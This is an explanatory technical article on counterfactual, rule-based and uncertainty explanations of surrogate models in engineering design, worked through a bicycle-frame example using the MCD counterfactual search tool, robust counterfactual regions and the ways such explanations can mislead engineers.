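# Counterfactual, rule-based and uncertainty-visualisation explanations in engineering decision support

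## What must an engineer judge in an AI recommendation, and what can an explanation add?

Engineering decision support is software that helps an engineer choose between designs, either by predicting how a design will perform or by proposing changes to it. The predictions have long come from numerical simulation, which computes stresses, air flow or heat from a digital model of the part. Simulation is slow, so engineers increasingly replace it with a surrogate model, a fast machine-learned model trained on stored simulation or test results. *PhysicsBench* (2026), which introduces a public leaderboard for surrogate models, describes their predictions as near-instantaneous. This speed lets a search program try thousands of variants and recommend the best. A recommendation is a design, change or action that an engineer may accept or reject. Most surrogate models are too complex for people to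 see how they reach their outputs, and the field of explainable AI develops methods for showing why a model gave a particular output.

A bicycle builder, for example, has a steel road frame that is heavier than it should be. A tool proposes new tube diameters and wall thicknesses, and predicts that the new frame will be about a third lighter with a safety factor above 1.5. The safety factor is the load a part can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear, so a value below 1 means predicted failure. This example is close to a real case in *MCD*, where Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023) built a search tool that made similar recommendations for a 4.26 kg frame. The builder must decide whether to start cutting tubes for a frame that nobody has yet welded or loaded.

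### From the part to the recommendation

Several approximations separate the predicted safety factor from the steel. A simulation only approximates the true performance, because of its assumptions, as *EngiBench* (2025), a framework for research on data-driven design, sets out in its statement of the problem. The surrogate approximates in turn. The total error is therefore a sum:

surrogate's value − true value = (surrogate's value − simulated value) + (simulated value − true value)

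Suppose the surrogate gives 1.5, a full simulation of the same frame would give 1.3, and the actual value for the welded frame would be 0.95. The total error is 0.55, of which 0.2 comes from the surrogate and 0.35 from the simulation. Developers usually test a surrogate on simulation results held back from training, which can reveal only the surrogate's error of 0.2.

The data behind the bicycle tool come from *FRAMED*, in which Regenwetter, Weaver and Ahmed (2022) simulated 4,118 frames adapted from designs by builders and enthusiasts. The original designs did not specify an alloy, so the researchers used typical properties for steel, aluminium and titanium. They left out the rounded fillets where tubes meet. They applied loads of up to 2,000 N, and note that an earlier study of aggressive off-road riding measured 4,000 N at the rear wheel. When they refined the mesh, the grid of small cells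 on which the simulation solves its equations, the displacements settled but the safety factors never quite did, apparently because the sharp tube junctions in the digital model concentrate stress without limit. The researchers warn users to expect some error in the safety factors.

The researchers then compared simulated deflections with published physical tests of three frames. The simulated values were 17% to 32% too low, though the researchers suspect some of the gap comes from give in the clamp that held the real frames. The comparison covers only stiffness and mass. Nobody broke a frame to check the safety factor, so it has the least support even though it matters most to the builder.

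The surrogate adds its own error. The best model that Regenwetter and colleagues found for the FRAMED data had a coefficient of determination (R²) of 0.605 across the structural outputs, which leaves roughly 40% of the variation in the simulated results unexplained. That figure applies to frames like those in the data. A surrogate's errors are known for designs near its training distribution, the kinds of design on which its developers trained it. In their survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy may fall when a surrogate extrapolates beyond its training data.

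The search can make this worse because it ranks candidates by predicted performance. A frame whose strength the surrogate overestimates is more likely to rank first than one whose strength it underestimates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, describe a related hazard from their work on a Hyundai tailgate. If the surrogate steers the generation of designs too strongly, it may drive candidates into sparsely sampled regions where its error grows. To address this, they rebuilt selected candidates in the original design software and simulated them again. One came out 7.1% lighter than the baseline, with 29.4% less displacement. This check removes the surrogate's error for the designs it covers, but not the simulation's own error.

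The search may also optimise for the wrong goal. The lightest structurally valid frame in the FRAMED data is very compact, perhaps made for a child, and Regenwetter and colleagues point out that an unconstrained search can reach "optimality" just by making the frame ever smaller. The recommendation could then be useless to an adult rider even if every prediction behind it were accurate.

### Why the model gave the output, and whether the output is true

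A builder who asks for an explanation may want to know why the model predicted 1.5, or whether the frame will hold. The builder can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

Suppose the surrogate is just the formula s = 0.4 + 0.8t, where s is the predicted safety factor and t is the wall thickness in millimetres of the down tube, which runs from the handlebars to the pedals. For a 1.5 mm wall, it gives 1.6. An explanation might read, "The prediction is 1.6 because the down tube is 1.5 mm thick, and each further tenth of a millimetre adds 0.08." Now suppose that, to save weight, the tool has also slimmed down a chain stay, one of the thin tubes running back to the rear wheel. The real frame breaks there, where the safety factor is 0.9 regardless of the down tube. The recommendation is wrong, even though the explanation describes the surrogate accurately.

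Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, whether or not the model is right. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) measures it by sampling points around the input and calculating the share at which the explanation gives the same output as the model, or nearly the same. The down-tube explanation would score 1, the maximum, however many frames broke. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that an explanation can be highly faithful and still poor because the model performs badly.

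Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, but neither tests whether the model reaches its answers in the way the world does. For example, a surrogate trained on bicycle frames whose builders always paired thick down tubes with thick stays could predict strength very well from the down tube alone, and a faithful explanation would attribute the strength to the down tube. A builder who then thickened only the down tube would gain little. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific discovery, and they accept that an accurate model is enough if one only wants a prediction. Their argument also applies to a recommendation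 to change a dimension, because such a recommendation assumes that the change will cause the improvement.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues more favourably that scientists can learn from approximate explanations, as they do from idealised models that are strictly false, as long as they know where the explanations depart from the truth. The two views overlap, since Oh and Jin also allow that an explanation can supply a hypothesis to test against other evidence.

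That seems right for the builder. Someone who reads that only the down tube counts can see that the model ignores the stays, and can run one simulation to check them. The explanation helps because it accurately shows what a bad model relies on. *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar medical case, in which models that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. An accurate list of those features would have been grounds for rejecting the models, if the reader knew enough medicine to see that the features were unrelated to the disease.

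### Kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different, specified output. For example, "with a down tube 0.3 mm thicker, the predicted safety factor would pass 1.5." A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement of conditions under which the model gives a certain output, such as "if the frame is steel and the down tube is at least 1.2 mm thick, the model predicts no failure." An uncertainty display shows how far the prediction may be from the true value, such as "1.5, and probably between 1.1 and 1.9." Because counterfactuals and rules instead describe the model, Palar and colleagues treat uncertainty quantification as a complement to explanation and caution against confusing the two.

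The common alternative is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the design in question, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Another method, SHAP, takes the difference between this prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Love and colleagues illustrate attribution with an imaginary construction project. A tool gives the project an 82% risk of delay and lists an unreliable subcontractor and a late design among the main factors. This tells the manager which factors mattered, but not how much they would have to change. In their imaginary counterfactual example, a site supervisor learns that cutting the share of inexperienced workers from 40% to below 20% and inspecting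 scaffolding twice a week would lower the predicted risk of a serious incident from 72% to 28%. They also cite a warning from earlier research that LIME can miss important features if its settings are poor.

All of these examples are local explanations, which each explain one output of a model. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. A standard global measure is the Sobol' index, the fraction of the output's variance that an input accounts for (in its usual form, it assumes that the inputs vary independently). Over thousands of frames, material might have a high index and the down tube a modest one, even though the only problem with this frame is its thin down tube. The builder therefore needs the local explanation, while whoever approves the surrogate for general use has more need of the global one, to check whether the model's overall trends make physical sense.

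People can read some models directly, so these models need no separate explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a small decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input. Other models need an explanation added afterwards, called a "post-hoc" explanation. On the FRAMED bicycle data, the best single decision tree that Regenwetter and colleagues found was less accurate than a combination of many models, with an R² of 0.440 against 0.605. The tree was not small either, since its seven levels of questions allow up to 128 end points. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is no gap between the two, but it can be as wrong about the frame as any other model.

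### What counts as success

An explanation succeeds if it helps the engineer accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, uses the term appropriate reliance for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

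The table shows how an imaginary engineer responds to 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Each cell gives the count without explanations, then, after the arrow, the count with explanations that make the tool seem more trustworthy.

| | Recommendation is right (80) | Recommendation is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer accepts** | Correct acceptance: 60 → 76 | Overreliance: 8 → 18 |
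| **Engineer rejects** | Underreliance: 20 → 4 | Correct rejection: 12 → 2 |

With explanations, the engineer trusts the AI more and accepts 94 recommendations instead of 68. Correct decisions also rise, from 72 to 78, because most of the advice was right. But the engineer can now barely tell good advice from bad. The acceptance rate has risen from 75% to 95% for right advice and from 40% to 90% for wrong advice. If building a weak frame costs 20 times as much as passing up a sound one, the total cost roughly doubles, from 180 units to 364.

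The overall acceptance rate is, by itself, a poor measure of how well people judge recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a tool that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Given three recommendations, one of them wrong, a person who accepts only the two right ones makes no mistakes, while a person who accepts the wrong one and one of the right ones makes only one correct decision.

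Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) asks for the person's own decision before showing the advice, and counts overreliance only when someone abandons a correct decision for wrong advice. In design work, people may also follow advice part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a measure of this called the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own answer towards the tool's. A builder who had planned a 2.0 mm wall, saw a recommendation of 1.2 mm and settled on 1.6 mm would have moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5. The weight does not show whether 1.6 mm was a good choice.

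*The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that underreliance has been studied less than overreliance and can do as much harm. For a bicycle frame, underreliance could add extra weight and overreliance could lead to an injury, so an engineer would want to know the two error rates separately.

### What sets engineering apart

In the textbook example of an explanation, a model approves or refuses a loan, and the applicant asks what would have changed the decision. A safety factor, by contrast, is a number on a continuous scale, and someone has to choose the value that counts as a pass. Predictions of 1.05 and 1.9 both pass a threshold of 1, but a modest prediction error could mean that the design rated 1.05 actually fails.

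Design goals can also conflict. Removing metal makes a frame lighter but usually weaker. When Regenwetter and colleagues used MCD to reduce only mass, it returned frames with an average predicted safety factor of about 0.5. An explanation of the mass prediction alone would not have revealed the low safety factor.

Dimensions also depend on one another. A thicker shaft, for example, needs a bearing with a wider hole. In the tailgate project, Lee and colleagues redefined many dimensions as offsets from a reference dimension, so that moving one feature moves those that depend on it. They caution that a set of dimensions can fail to produce a valid digital model even when each is within its permitted limits. An explanation that varies one dimension and holds the rest fixed may therefore describe a part that nobody can make. Palar and colleagues say that standard explanation methods handle strongly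 correlated inputs badly.

Data are scarce because each example takes so much computation. Son, Sugiura and colleagues at Siemens write in *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026) that a detailed simulation of the air flow around a car can take hours. One simulation of a design in *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) takes about 96 core hours, so a thousand would keep a single processor core busy for about eleven years. The FRAMED set, with 4,118 bicycle frames, is large for the field, but each frame has 37 variables, and even two values per variable would give about 137 billion combinations. Most designs that a search could propose therefore have few close neighbours in the set.

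According to Regenwetter and colleagues, designers may often not realise that a frame is structurally deficient until they physically test it. By then the builder has bought and welded the tubes, and may have accepted several more recommendations from the same tool. In the team's own simulations, 3,419 of the 4,118 frames failed under at least one load, but the researchers had assigned the wall thicknesses at random, so the count does not measure the original designers' skill.

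## How is a counterfactual explanation computed for a design?

Counterfactual explanations of machine-learned models began with automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling a person who has received such a decision what small change to their data would have altered it. The person does not need to understand the model's internal logic. The computation requires only a model, an input and a desired output, so an engineer can apply it to a surrogate model whose input is a bicycle frame design.

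### The optimisation problem

Let x be the original design, x′ a candidate design, f the surrogate and y* the prediction that the engineer wants. The counterfactual is the feasible design x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · (f(x′) − y*)²

The first term is the distance between the original design and the candidate, which keeps the change small. The second term penalises missing the target. λ sets how much a miss counts compared with a change to the design. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem several times, raising λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

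The toy surrogate is again s = 0.4 + 0.8t, where t is the wall thickness of the down tube in millimetres. A 1.0 mm wall gives a predicted safety factor of 1.2, and the builder wants 1.5. The distance is the change in thickness in millimetres. With λ = 1, the penalty for missing the target is too small to justify any change. With λ = 10, the best wall is 0.30 mm thicker, which raises the prediction to 1.44. With λ = 100, it is 0.37 mm thicker and the prediction is 1.49. As λ grows, the increase approaches 0.375 mm, which gives exactly 1.5. Many later methods replace the penalty with a strict requirement to meet the target, and minimise only the distance.

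When a model has several inputs, the choice of distance measure largely determines which of them change. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. Their first attempt produced fractional and negative values for race, which is coded only as 0 or 1 in the data. The equivalent error in a bicycle design would be a frame that is 0.3 titanium. They then restricted race to the two valid codes. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the counterfactual then had a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grade average adds little to a plain squared distance. After the researchers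 rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

Frames raise the same problem, since a 10 mm change is small for a tube's length but very large for its wall thickness. As a default, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a value and the median, and adding up the results. Minimising this sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to read.

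The search must also stay within feasible designs. Palar and colleagues formulate the problem to allow only candidates that respect physical laws, boundary conditions and manufacturing limits. Without such a constraint, the smallest change that flips an image classifier's label is often barely visible to people, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that being possible is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original.

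Limits on single dimensions do not ensure this, because dimensions depend on one another. A frame's seat tube, for example, must be wide enough to take the seat post. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes a method that first builds a graph of such relations between features. It then draws candidates from the data, or from the graph if no data are available. Finally, it searches within the observed ranges and any limits an expert has added, keeps a listed set of features fixed, and penalises candidates that contradict the graph.

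Finding the closest feasible counterfactual can be very hard. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, prove that even deciding whether any input reaches the target is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most methods are therefore heuristics, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes "strong" counterfactuals, which are the nearest that exist, from "weak" ones, which are just nearby points with a different output. Practical algorithms usually return weak ones, so the builder can usually conclude only that a change of 0.375 mm is enough to reach the target. A strong counterfactual would also show that no smaller change is enough.

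### Choosing a target for a continuous output

When the predicted output is continuous, such as a safety factor, the engineer has to specify a threshold or range for the counterfactual to reach. Otherwise, a trivial change to the frame that moves the predicted safety factor from 1.240 to 1.241 could count as a counterfactual, which would be useless. *counterfactuals* (2023), which presents a software package for the R programming language, includes an interval of desired predictions in its definition of a counterfactual. Palar and colleagues consider counterfactuals less intuitive for continuous outputs because there is no natural boundary to cross, but expect them to be useful in reliability analysis.

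Spooner and colleagues point out that the answer can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose the predicted safety factor reaches 1.49 at a wall thickness of 1.4 mm but doesn't reach 1.50 until 2.2 mm. Raising the target from 1.49 to 1.50 then changes the answer from a 1.4 mm wall to a 2.2 mm wall, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with a smooth score. It is zero at the original prediction, peaks at a distance the user must still choose, and then falls, so a candidate near the peak scores almost as well as one at the peak.

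The difficulty is smaller, but still present, for a builder who has a fixed requirement, because 1.5 is then not arbitrary. Running the search for 1.45 as well as 1.50 takes little extra work and shows whether relaxing the requirement slightly would save a lot of metal.

### How MCD searches

The bicycle example used Multi-objective Counterfactuals for Design (MCD), a tool that Regenwetter and colleagues built for problems with several requirements at once. The user supplies an original design, at least one evaluator (a surrogate, a simulation or a formula that scores a design) and at least one required range for an evaluator's output. A dataset of existing designs is optional but recommended.

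Where the formula above adds distance and penalty into one sum, MCD treats each aim separately. It takes this approach, and two of its three standard aims, from an earlier method called MOC. It tries to make all three of these quantities small:

- **Gower distance to the original.** For a numerical feature, this is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a category such as material, it is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. The distance is the average over all features.
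- **Share of features changed.** A frame that differs from the original in 5 of its 37 features scores 5/37, or about 0.14.
- **Distance to known designs.** This is the average Gower distance to the few most similar designs in the dataset. Regenwetter and colleagues include it to keep the search near the training distribution, and because a design that resembles existing ones is more likely to be buildable. It is a crude stand-in for the surrogate's uncertainty, which some other counterfactual methods estimate directly.

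The user can add further aims, such as low mass. Hard constraints take priority over all aims and include the required ranges for predictions, upper and lower limits on dimensions, and lists of permitted categories. The user can also lock features. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of the rider's weight, which affects the load on the frame but which a designer cannot change.

The search uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts with the original design and a set of random designs, some of which may come from the dataset. In each round, it combines and mutates designs, then selects which to keep. It ranks designs that meet the constraints above those that break them. Among the valid designs, it favours those that no other design dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A 2.3 kg frame with twelve changed features and a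 2.8 kg frame with four can both survive, because the first is lighter and the second has fewer changes. The algorithm also favours designs with few close neighbours in the population, which preserves variety.

Regenwetter and colleagues added a "repair" operator that randomly resets individual features to their original values. Without it, nearly every feature would soon count as changed, because once a wall thickness has mutated from 0.52 mm to 0.5317 mm, random mutation will almost never return it to exactly 0.52 mm.

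For the bicycle frame, the search ran for 100 rounds with a population of 500, or up to 50,000 evaluations. A search of this size would be hard to run without a surrogate. Even with one, prediction takes most of the run time. In a larger case with six requirements and about 15,000 evaluations, the evaluators took 375 seconds, the genetic algorithm 9 seconds and MCD's own additions 20 seconds.

The user states priorities only after the search. MCD scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the aims, then picks a set of high-scoring designs that differ from one another. If the results look too unlike the original, the user can raise the weight on closeness and select again without repeating the search. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional problem that has five separate regions of valid designs. With a high weight on closeness, most of the ten selected designs came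 from the nearest region. With a high weight on diversity, two came from each region. With a high weight on changing few parameters, every selected design differed from the original in only one.

### The bicycle frame

The original frame is steel, weighs 4.26 kg and has a predicted safety factor of 1.24. Regenwetter and colleagues expect experts to point to its down tube, whose 0.52 mm wall is too thin, so other parts have to be stronger to compensate. They gave MCD three queries about this frame and generated three results for each. The first query required only a mass below 3 kg. The second added a safety factor of at least 1.5. The third kept both requirements and locked the material.

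| Query | Material | Down-tube wall (mm) | Safety factor | Mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | Steel | 0.52 | 1.24 | 4.26 |
| Mass only | Steel | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| | Steel | 0.52 | 0.27 | 1.64 |
| | Steel | 0.52 | 0.76 | 2.48 |
| Mass and safety factor | Aluminium | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| | Titanium | 2.46 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| | Aluminium | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Mass and safety factor, steel locked | Steel | 2.44 | 2.05 | 2.93 |
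| | Steel | 3.38 | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| | Steel | 3.22 | 1.58 | 2.71 |

Every mass and safety factor in the table is a surrogate model's prediction. The safety factors cover only one load case, with forces acting in the plane of the frame.

When the query constrained only mass, MCD found hundreds of frames below 3 kg. The three in the table have a mean predicted safety factor of 0.52, and all three would fail under the expected load. We learn little from them about how the surrogate predicts strength, because the search used only the mass prediction. But they do show that the query left out a requirement, since the builder wanted a lighter frame that would still carry a rider.

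The down tube may still affect mass, even though it is unchanged in these three frames. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the model's dependencies.

The changes to the frames are also not minimal. The builder asked for 3 kg, but one frame weighs 1.64 kg, probably because the search was also trying to minimise mass. Another frame's stack (the height from the pedal axle to the top of the head tube) grew by 5.2 mm, which seems unnecessary in a lighter frame. The builder can check whether a change like this matters by resetting only that feature and running the surrogate again.

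With requirements on both mass and safety factor, the mean safety factor rises to about 1.8 and the mean mass is 2.3 kg. All three frames have a much thicker down tube, which matches the experts' likely diagnosis and is some evidence that the surrogate has learned a real structural relationship. However, all three also switch from steel to aluminium or titanium, so the builder cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the tube and how much from the metal.

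Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the new material would probably raise the cost considerably, and MCD did not model cost. The Gower distance may have made the switch more likely. Changing the material of a 37-feature frame adds 1/37 to the distance, the same as moving one tube's thickness across its whole range in the data, but the change of material is far larger for a builder whose tools and welding skills are for steel.

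With the material locked to steel, MCD found tens of valid frames, and the three in the table average 2.7 kg with a safety factor of 1.9. MIT's DeCoDE Lab, where the tool was developed, reports that the search consistently thickened the down tube, which allowed it to remove metal from other parts. The predicted benefit of a thick down tube evidently does not depend on changing the metal, but it may depend on the other dimensions that changed at the same time. To isolate the down tube's effect, the builder could lock every other feature and search again.

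A hand calculation can also test whether a counterfactual is believable. A steel down tube of ordinary size, 32 mm across and 600 mm long, weighs about 0.24 kg with a 0.52 mm wall and about 1.43 kg with a 3.38 mm wall. If the down tube of the 2.31 kg frame is roughly that size, the rest of the frame must have lost mass, going from about 4.0 kg to about 0.9 kg. The builder would want to see which parts had become so light, and to check the mass prediction, before relying on the safety factor of 2.06.

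### Searching for a design and explaining a model

Regenwetter and colleagues state that MCD's main purpose is to find design modifications, not to explain evaluators. They call the process counterfactual search rather than counterfactual explanation. The mathematics is nearly the same for both purposes, but the preferred results differ.

An explanation is most informative near the point where the output changes. If the required safety factor is 1.5, a frame that differs from the original by a fraction of a millimetre and has a predicted value of 1.501 shows the builder precisely where the surrogate's prediction crosses the requirement. But it is a poor design, because a tiny prediction error could mean that the actual safety factor is below 1.5. A frame with a safety factor of 2.05 and many changed dimensions is a better candidate for building, but it shows little about which changes mattered.

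MCD starts from the builder's old frame and looks for a better one, but a builder who already has a recommendation may want to start from the recommended frame and look for the nearest one that misses the requirement. The third steel frame has a predicted safety factor of 1.58, which is 0.08 above the limit. In the toy surrogate, a wall 0.1 mm thinner would remove that margin. If the real surrogate gave a similar result, the builder would know that the recommendation depends on a wall thickness that ordinary manufacturing variation could change.

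Counterfactual search also differs from conventional optimisation, which looks for the best designs regardless of how far they are from the existing one. Lee and colleagues, for example, mapped the trade-off between a tailgate's mass and its displacement under load, without trying to minimise changes to the existing tailgate. When they rebuilt and simulated three of the resulting designs, the lightest had 10.3% less mass than the baseline and the stiffest had 37.3% less displacement.

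Staying close to a known design can help when nobody has written down all the constraints. Regenwetter and colleagues compared MCD with plain NSGA-II on the bicycle problem and withheld the checks that detect impossible geometry. Afterwards, 35% of MCD's designs passed all the checks, compared with 15% of plain NSGA-II's. Plain NSGA-II produced bicycles with tubes that cut through each other and pedals that blocked the front wheel from steering.

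Engineering uses are recent. In March 2023, Regenwetter and colleagues searched the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' digital library for "counterfactual explanations" and found nothing. Choi and Dubey (2025), in *Clustering-Guided Counterfactual Design Evolution*, have since developed another genetic algorithm for engineering design, which they report produces more valid counterfactuals than earlier methods, which had difficulty handling designs with many features. *Studying the Generalization Behavior of Surrogate Models for Punch-Bending* (2026) applies the idea to manufacturing. Punch-bending forms metal sheet or wire into a target shape, and finding the right tool geometry and material properties usually takes expensive trial and error. The researchers train a surrogate model of the process and generate plausible counterfactuals, which serve directly as the recommended settings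 for a desired shape, as with MCD.

### Ranges instead of points

A counterfactual that consists of exact values is hard to carry out. No builder can cut a tube wall to exactly 1.125 mm, and because the search minimises distance, its answer often lies at the edge of the target, where a small error can put the design outside it. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compute a region in which every point is a counterfactual.

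One method looks for the design x′ closest to the original such that the prediction meets the target for x′ and for every design within a set distance ρ of it. If ρ limits the change in each feature separately, the region is a box. The engineer then gets an interval for each feature and can combine any values within those intervals. The method works with classifiers, but it can also handle a predicted safety factor, because a requirement such as "at least 1.5" turns the number into a pass or a fail.

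To see the effect, give the toy surrogate a second input, the wall thickness c of the chain stays:

s = 0.2 + 0.8t + 0.5c

The frame has t = 1.0 mm and c = 0.8 mm, so its predicted safety factor is 1.4. The nearest single counterfactual, measured by the total change in millimetres, thickens the down tube to 1.125 mm and leaves the chain stays unchanged. This raises the prediction to exactly the required 1.5, so a chain stay even 0.01 mm too thin would bring it below the requirement.

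Now suppose that either wall may turn out up to 0.1 mm thicker or thinner than planned. Checking every combination is impossible, because there are infinitely many. Maragno and colleagues instead alternate between two smaller problems:

1. Find the closest design that meets the target for every deviation on a list. The list starts with only the case of no deviation, so the first answer is the 1.125 mm wall.
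2. Find the deviation within the box that does the most harm. Here both walls come out 0.1 mm too thin, and the prediction drops to 1.37. Add this deviation to the list and return to the first step.

The second answer is a down-tube wall of 1.2875 mm. Its worst case gives exactly 1.5, so the procedure stops. The builder can use any down-tube wall from 1.1875 to 1.3875 mm with any chain-stay wall from 0.7 to 0.9 mm. This tolerance requires a planned down-tube wall 0.1625 mm thicker than the single-point answer.

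Maragno and colleagues show that, for models whose output has no sudden jumps, the procedure ends after a finite number of steps and every point in the box then meets the target to within a small chosen margin. They develop versions for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. The user must choose ρ, and a larger value gives more freedom but moves the design farther from the original. For a machined part, the manufacturing tolerance is a natural choice for ρ.

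The method treats categories as fixed, so it could produce a region for the steel frame but could not compare steel with titanium. The guarantee also applies only to the current surrogate. However wide the box is, Maragno and colleagues can construct a case in which a small change to the surrogate's parameters, which retraining might cause, makes the chosen design miss the target.

*Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) uses a looser kind of region. It looks for a small set of features to change, with a range for each, and gives the probability that a design within those ranges gets the desired output. It also extends the ranges from one design to a group of similar designs. A builder with ten similar frames to lighten could then use one set of ranges for all of them, if the stated probability is high enough for a part that carries a rider.

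## When do counterfactual explanations mislead?

A counterfactual search returns the nearest design it can find that the surrogate predicts will meet the target. The result can mislead if the surrogate is wrong about that design, if the distance has little to do with the work needed to make the change, or if the builder reads more into the result than the search can support.

### Errors in the surrogate

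A counterfactual search accepts any frame with a high enough predicted safety factor, whether the frame is strong or the surrogate overestimates its strength. Suppose the search considers 1,000 small changes to a frame, and a full simulation would give every changed frame a safety factor of 1.4. The surrogate is fairly accurate, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target is 1.5, about 23 of the frames will have a predicted safety factor that meets it, and the search will count them as valid counterfactuals even though a full simulation would put them all at 1.4. A frame that really reaches 1.5 may need larger changes, in which case a search for the smallest change will return one of these 23 instead.

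Adversarial examples work in the same way as counterfactual explanations, by altering an input slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. A counterfactual is more likely to mislead the further it is from the training data. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 100 counterfactual methods and cites a finding that up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods lie outside the distribution of the data. It also shows two counterfactuals for one recording of brain activity. One is a real recording from the dataset, 38.29 units away from the original. The other is synthetic and only 3.88 units away, but it contains a spike that puts it outside the distribution.

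An engineer can check a counterfactual by simulating it before acting on it. One simulation is feasible even where thousands are not, and in the example it would return 1.4 and reveal the mistake. The engineer can then add that result to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again, perhaps several times, though this does not remove the simulation's own error.

The search can also stay near known designs, as MCD does by penalising distance from them. But this penalty applies both to designs the surrogate gets wrong and to good new ones. A frame with an unusual combination of tubes scores badly whether or not it is strong. An engineer who wants something new has to let the search go beyond the familiar region and run more simulations there.

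### Dimensions that must change together

Suppose a surrogate model of a gearbox predicts that a 20 mm shaft will wear out too early, and the counterfactual is a 21 mm shaft with everything else unchanged. That shaft would not fit its bearing. If the next bearing the supplier stocks has a 25 mm hole and an outer diameter of 47 mm instead of 42 mm, the shaft and the opening in the housing must both grow by 5 mm, which is a far larger change than the 1 mm in the explanation. Using a harder steel at the original diameter might have been a smaller change.

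The surrogate returns a prediction for any list of numbers, even one that describes a gearbox that cannot be assembled, and gives no warning. Regenwetter and colleagues say that a good design modification respects the links between design parameters, but MCD enforces a link only if the user supplies a check for it.

A simple constraint would reject any shaft that does not match its bearing. A causal model, which records which dimensions determine which others, can make the follow-on changes automatically, so that the distance counts changes to the bearing and housing as well as the shaft. Either way, someone has to write the relations down. Palar and colleagues describe model-based systems engineering, in which a firm keeps its requirements and the structure of its product in one linked model. Where one exists, such a model could supply many of the constraints.

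Learning the relations from past designs takes less effort, but it can produce a model that doesn't distinguish design habits from physical requirements. If builders have always paired thick down tubes with thick chain stays, the model may rule out thickening one without the other, although nothing physical prevents it.

### Many answers, one shown

In the two-input toy surrogate, s = 0.2 + 0.8t + 0.5c, the original frame has a predicted safety factor of 1.4. The builder can reach 1.5 by making the down tube 0.125 mm thicker or the chain stays 0.2 mm thicker. A method that counts changed dimensions ranks these two options equally, since each changes one. Combinations of the two changes also work, such as adding 0.0625 mm to the down tube and 0.1 mm to the chain stays. A builder who sees only the down tube change may conclude that the chain stays do not matter.

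Chance can determine which counterfactual explanation a user sees. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied DiCE, a popular tool, on census data. In the mode they used, DiCE replaces the values of randomly chosen features with values from other records, first one at a time and then more, and stops at the first combination that changes the prediction. They compared searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change sensitive ones such as sex. An exhaustive search would never have to change more features just because it had more to choose from. Yet in 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so the choice of random seed had mattered more than the restriction.

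Showing several different counterfactuals helps, though the set is still a selection, like the three light frames that MCD displayed out of hundreds.

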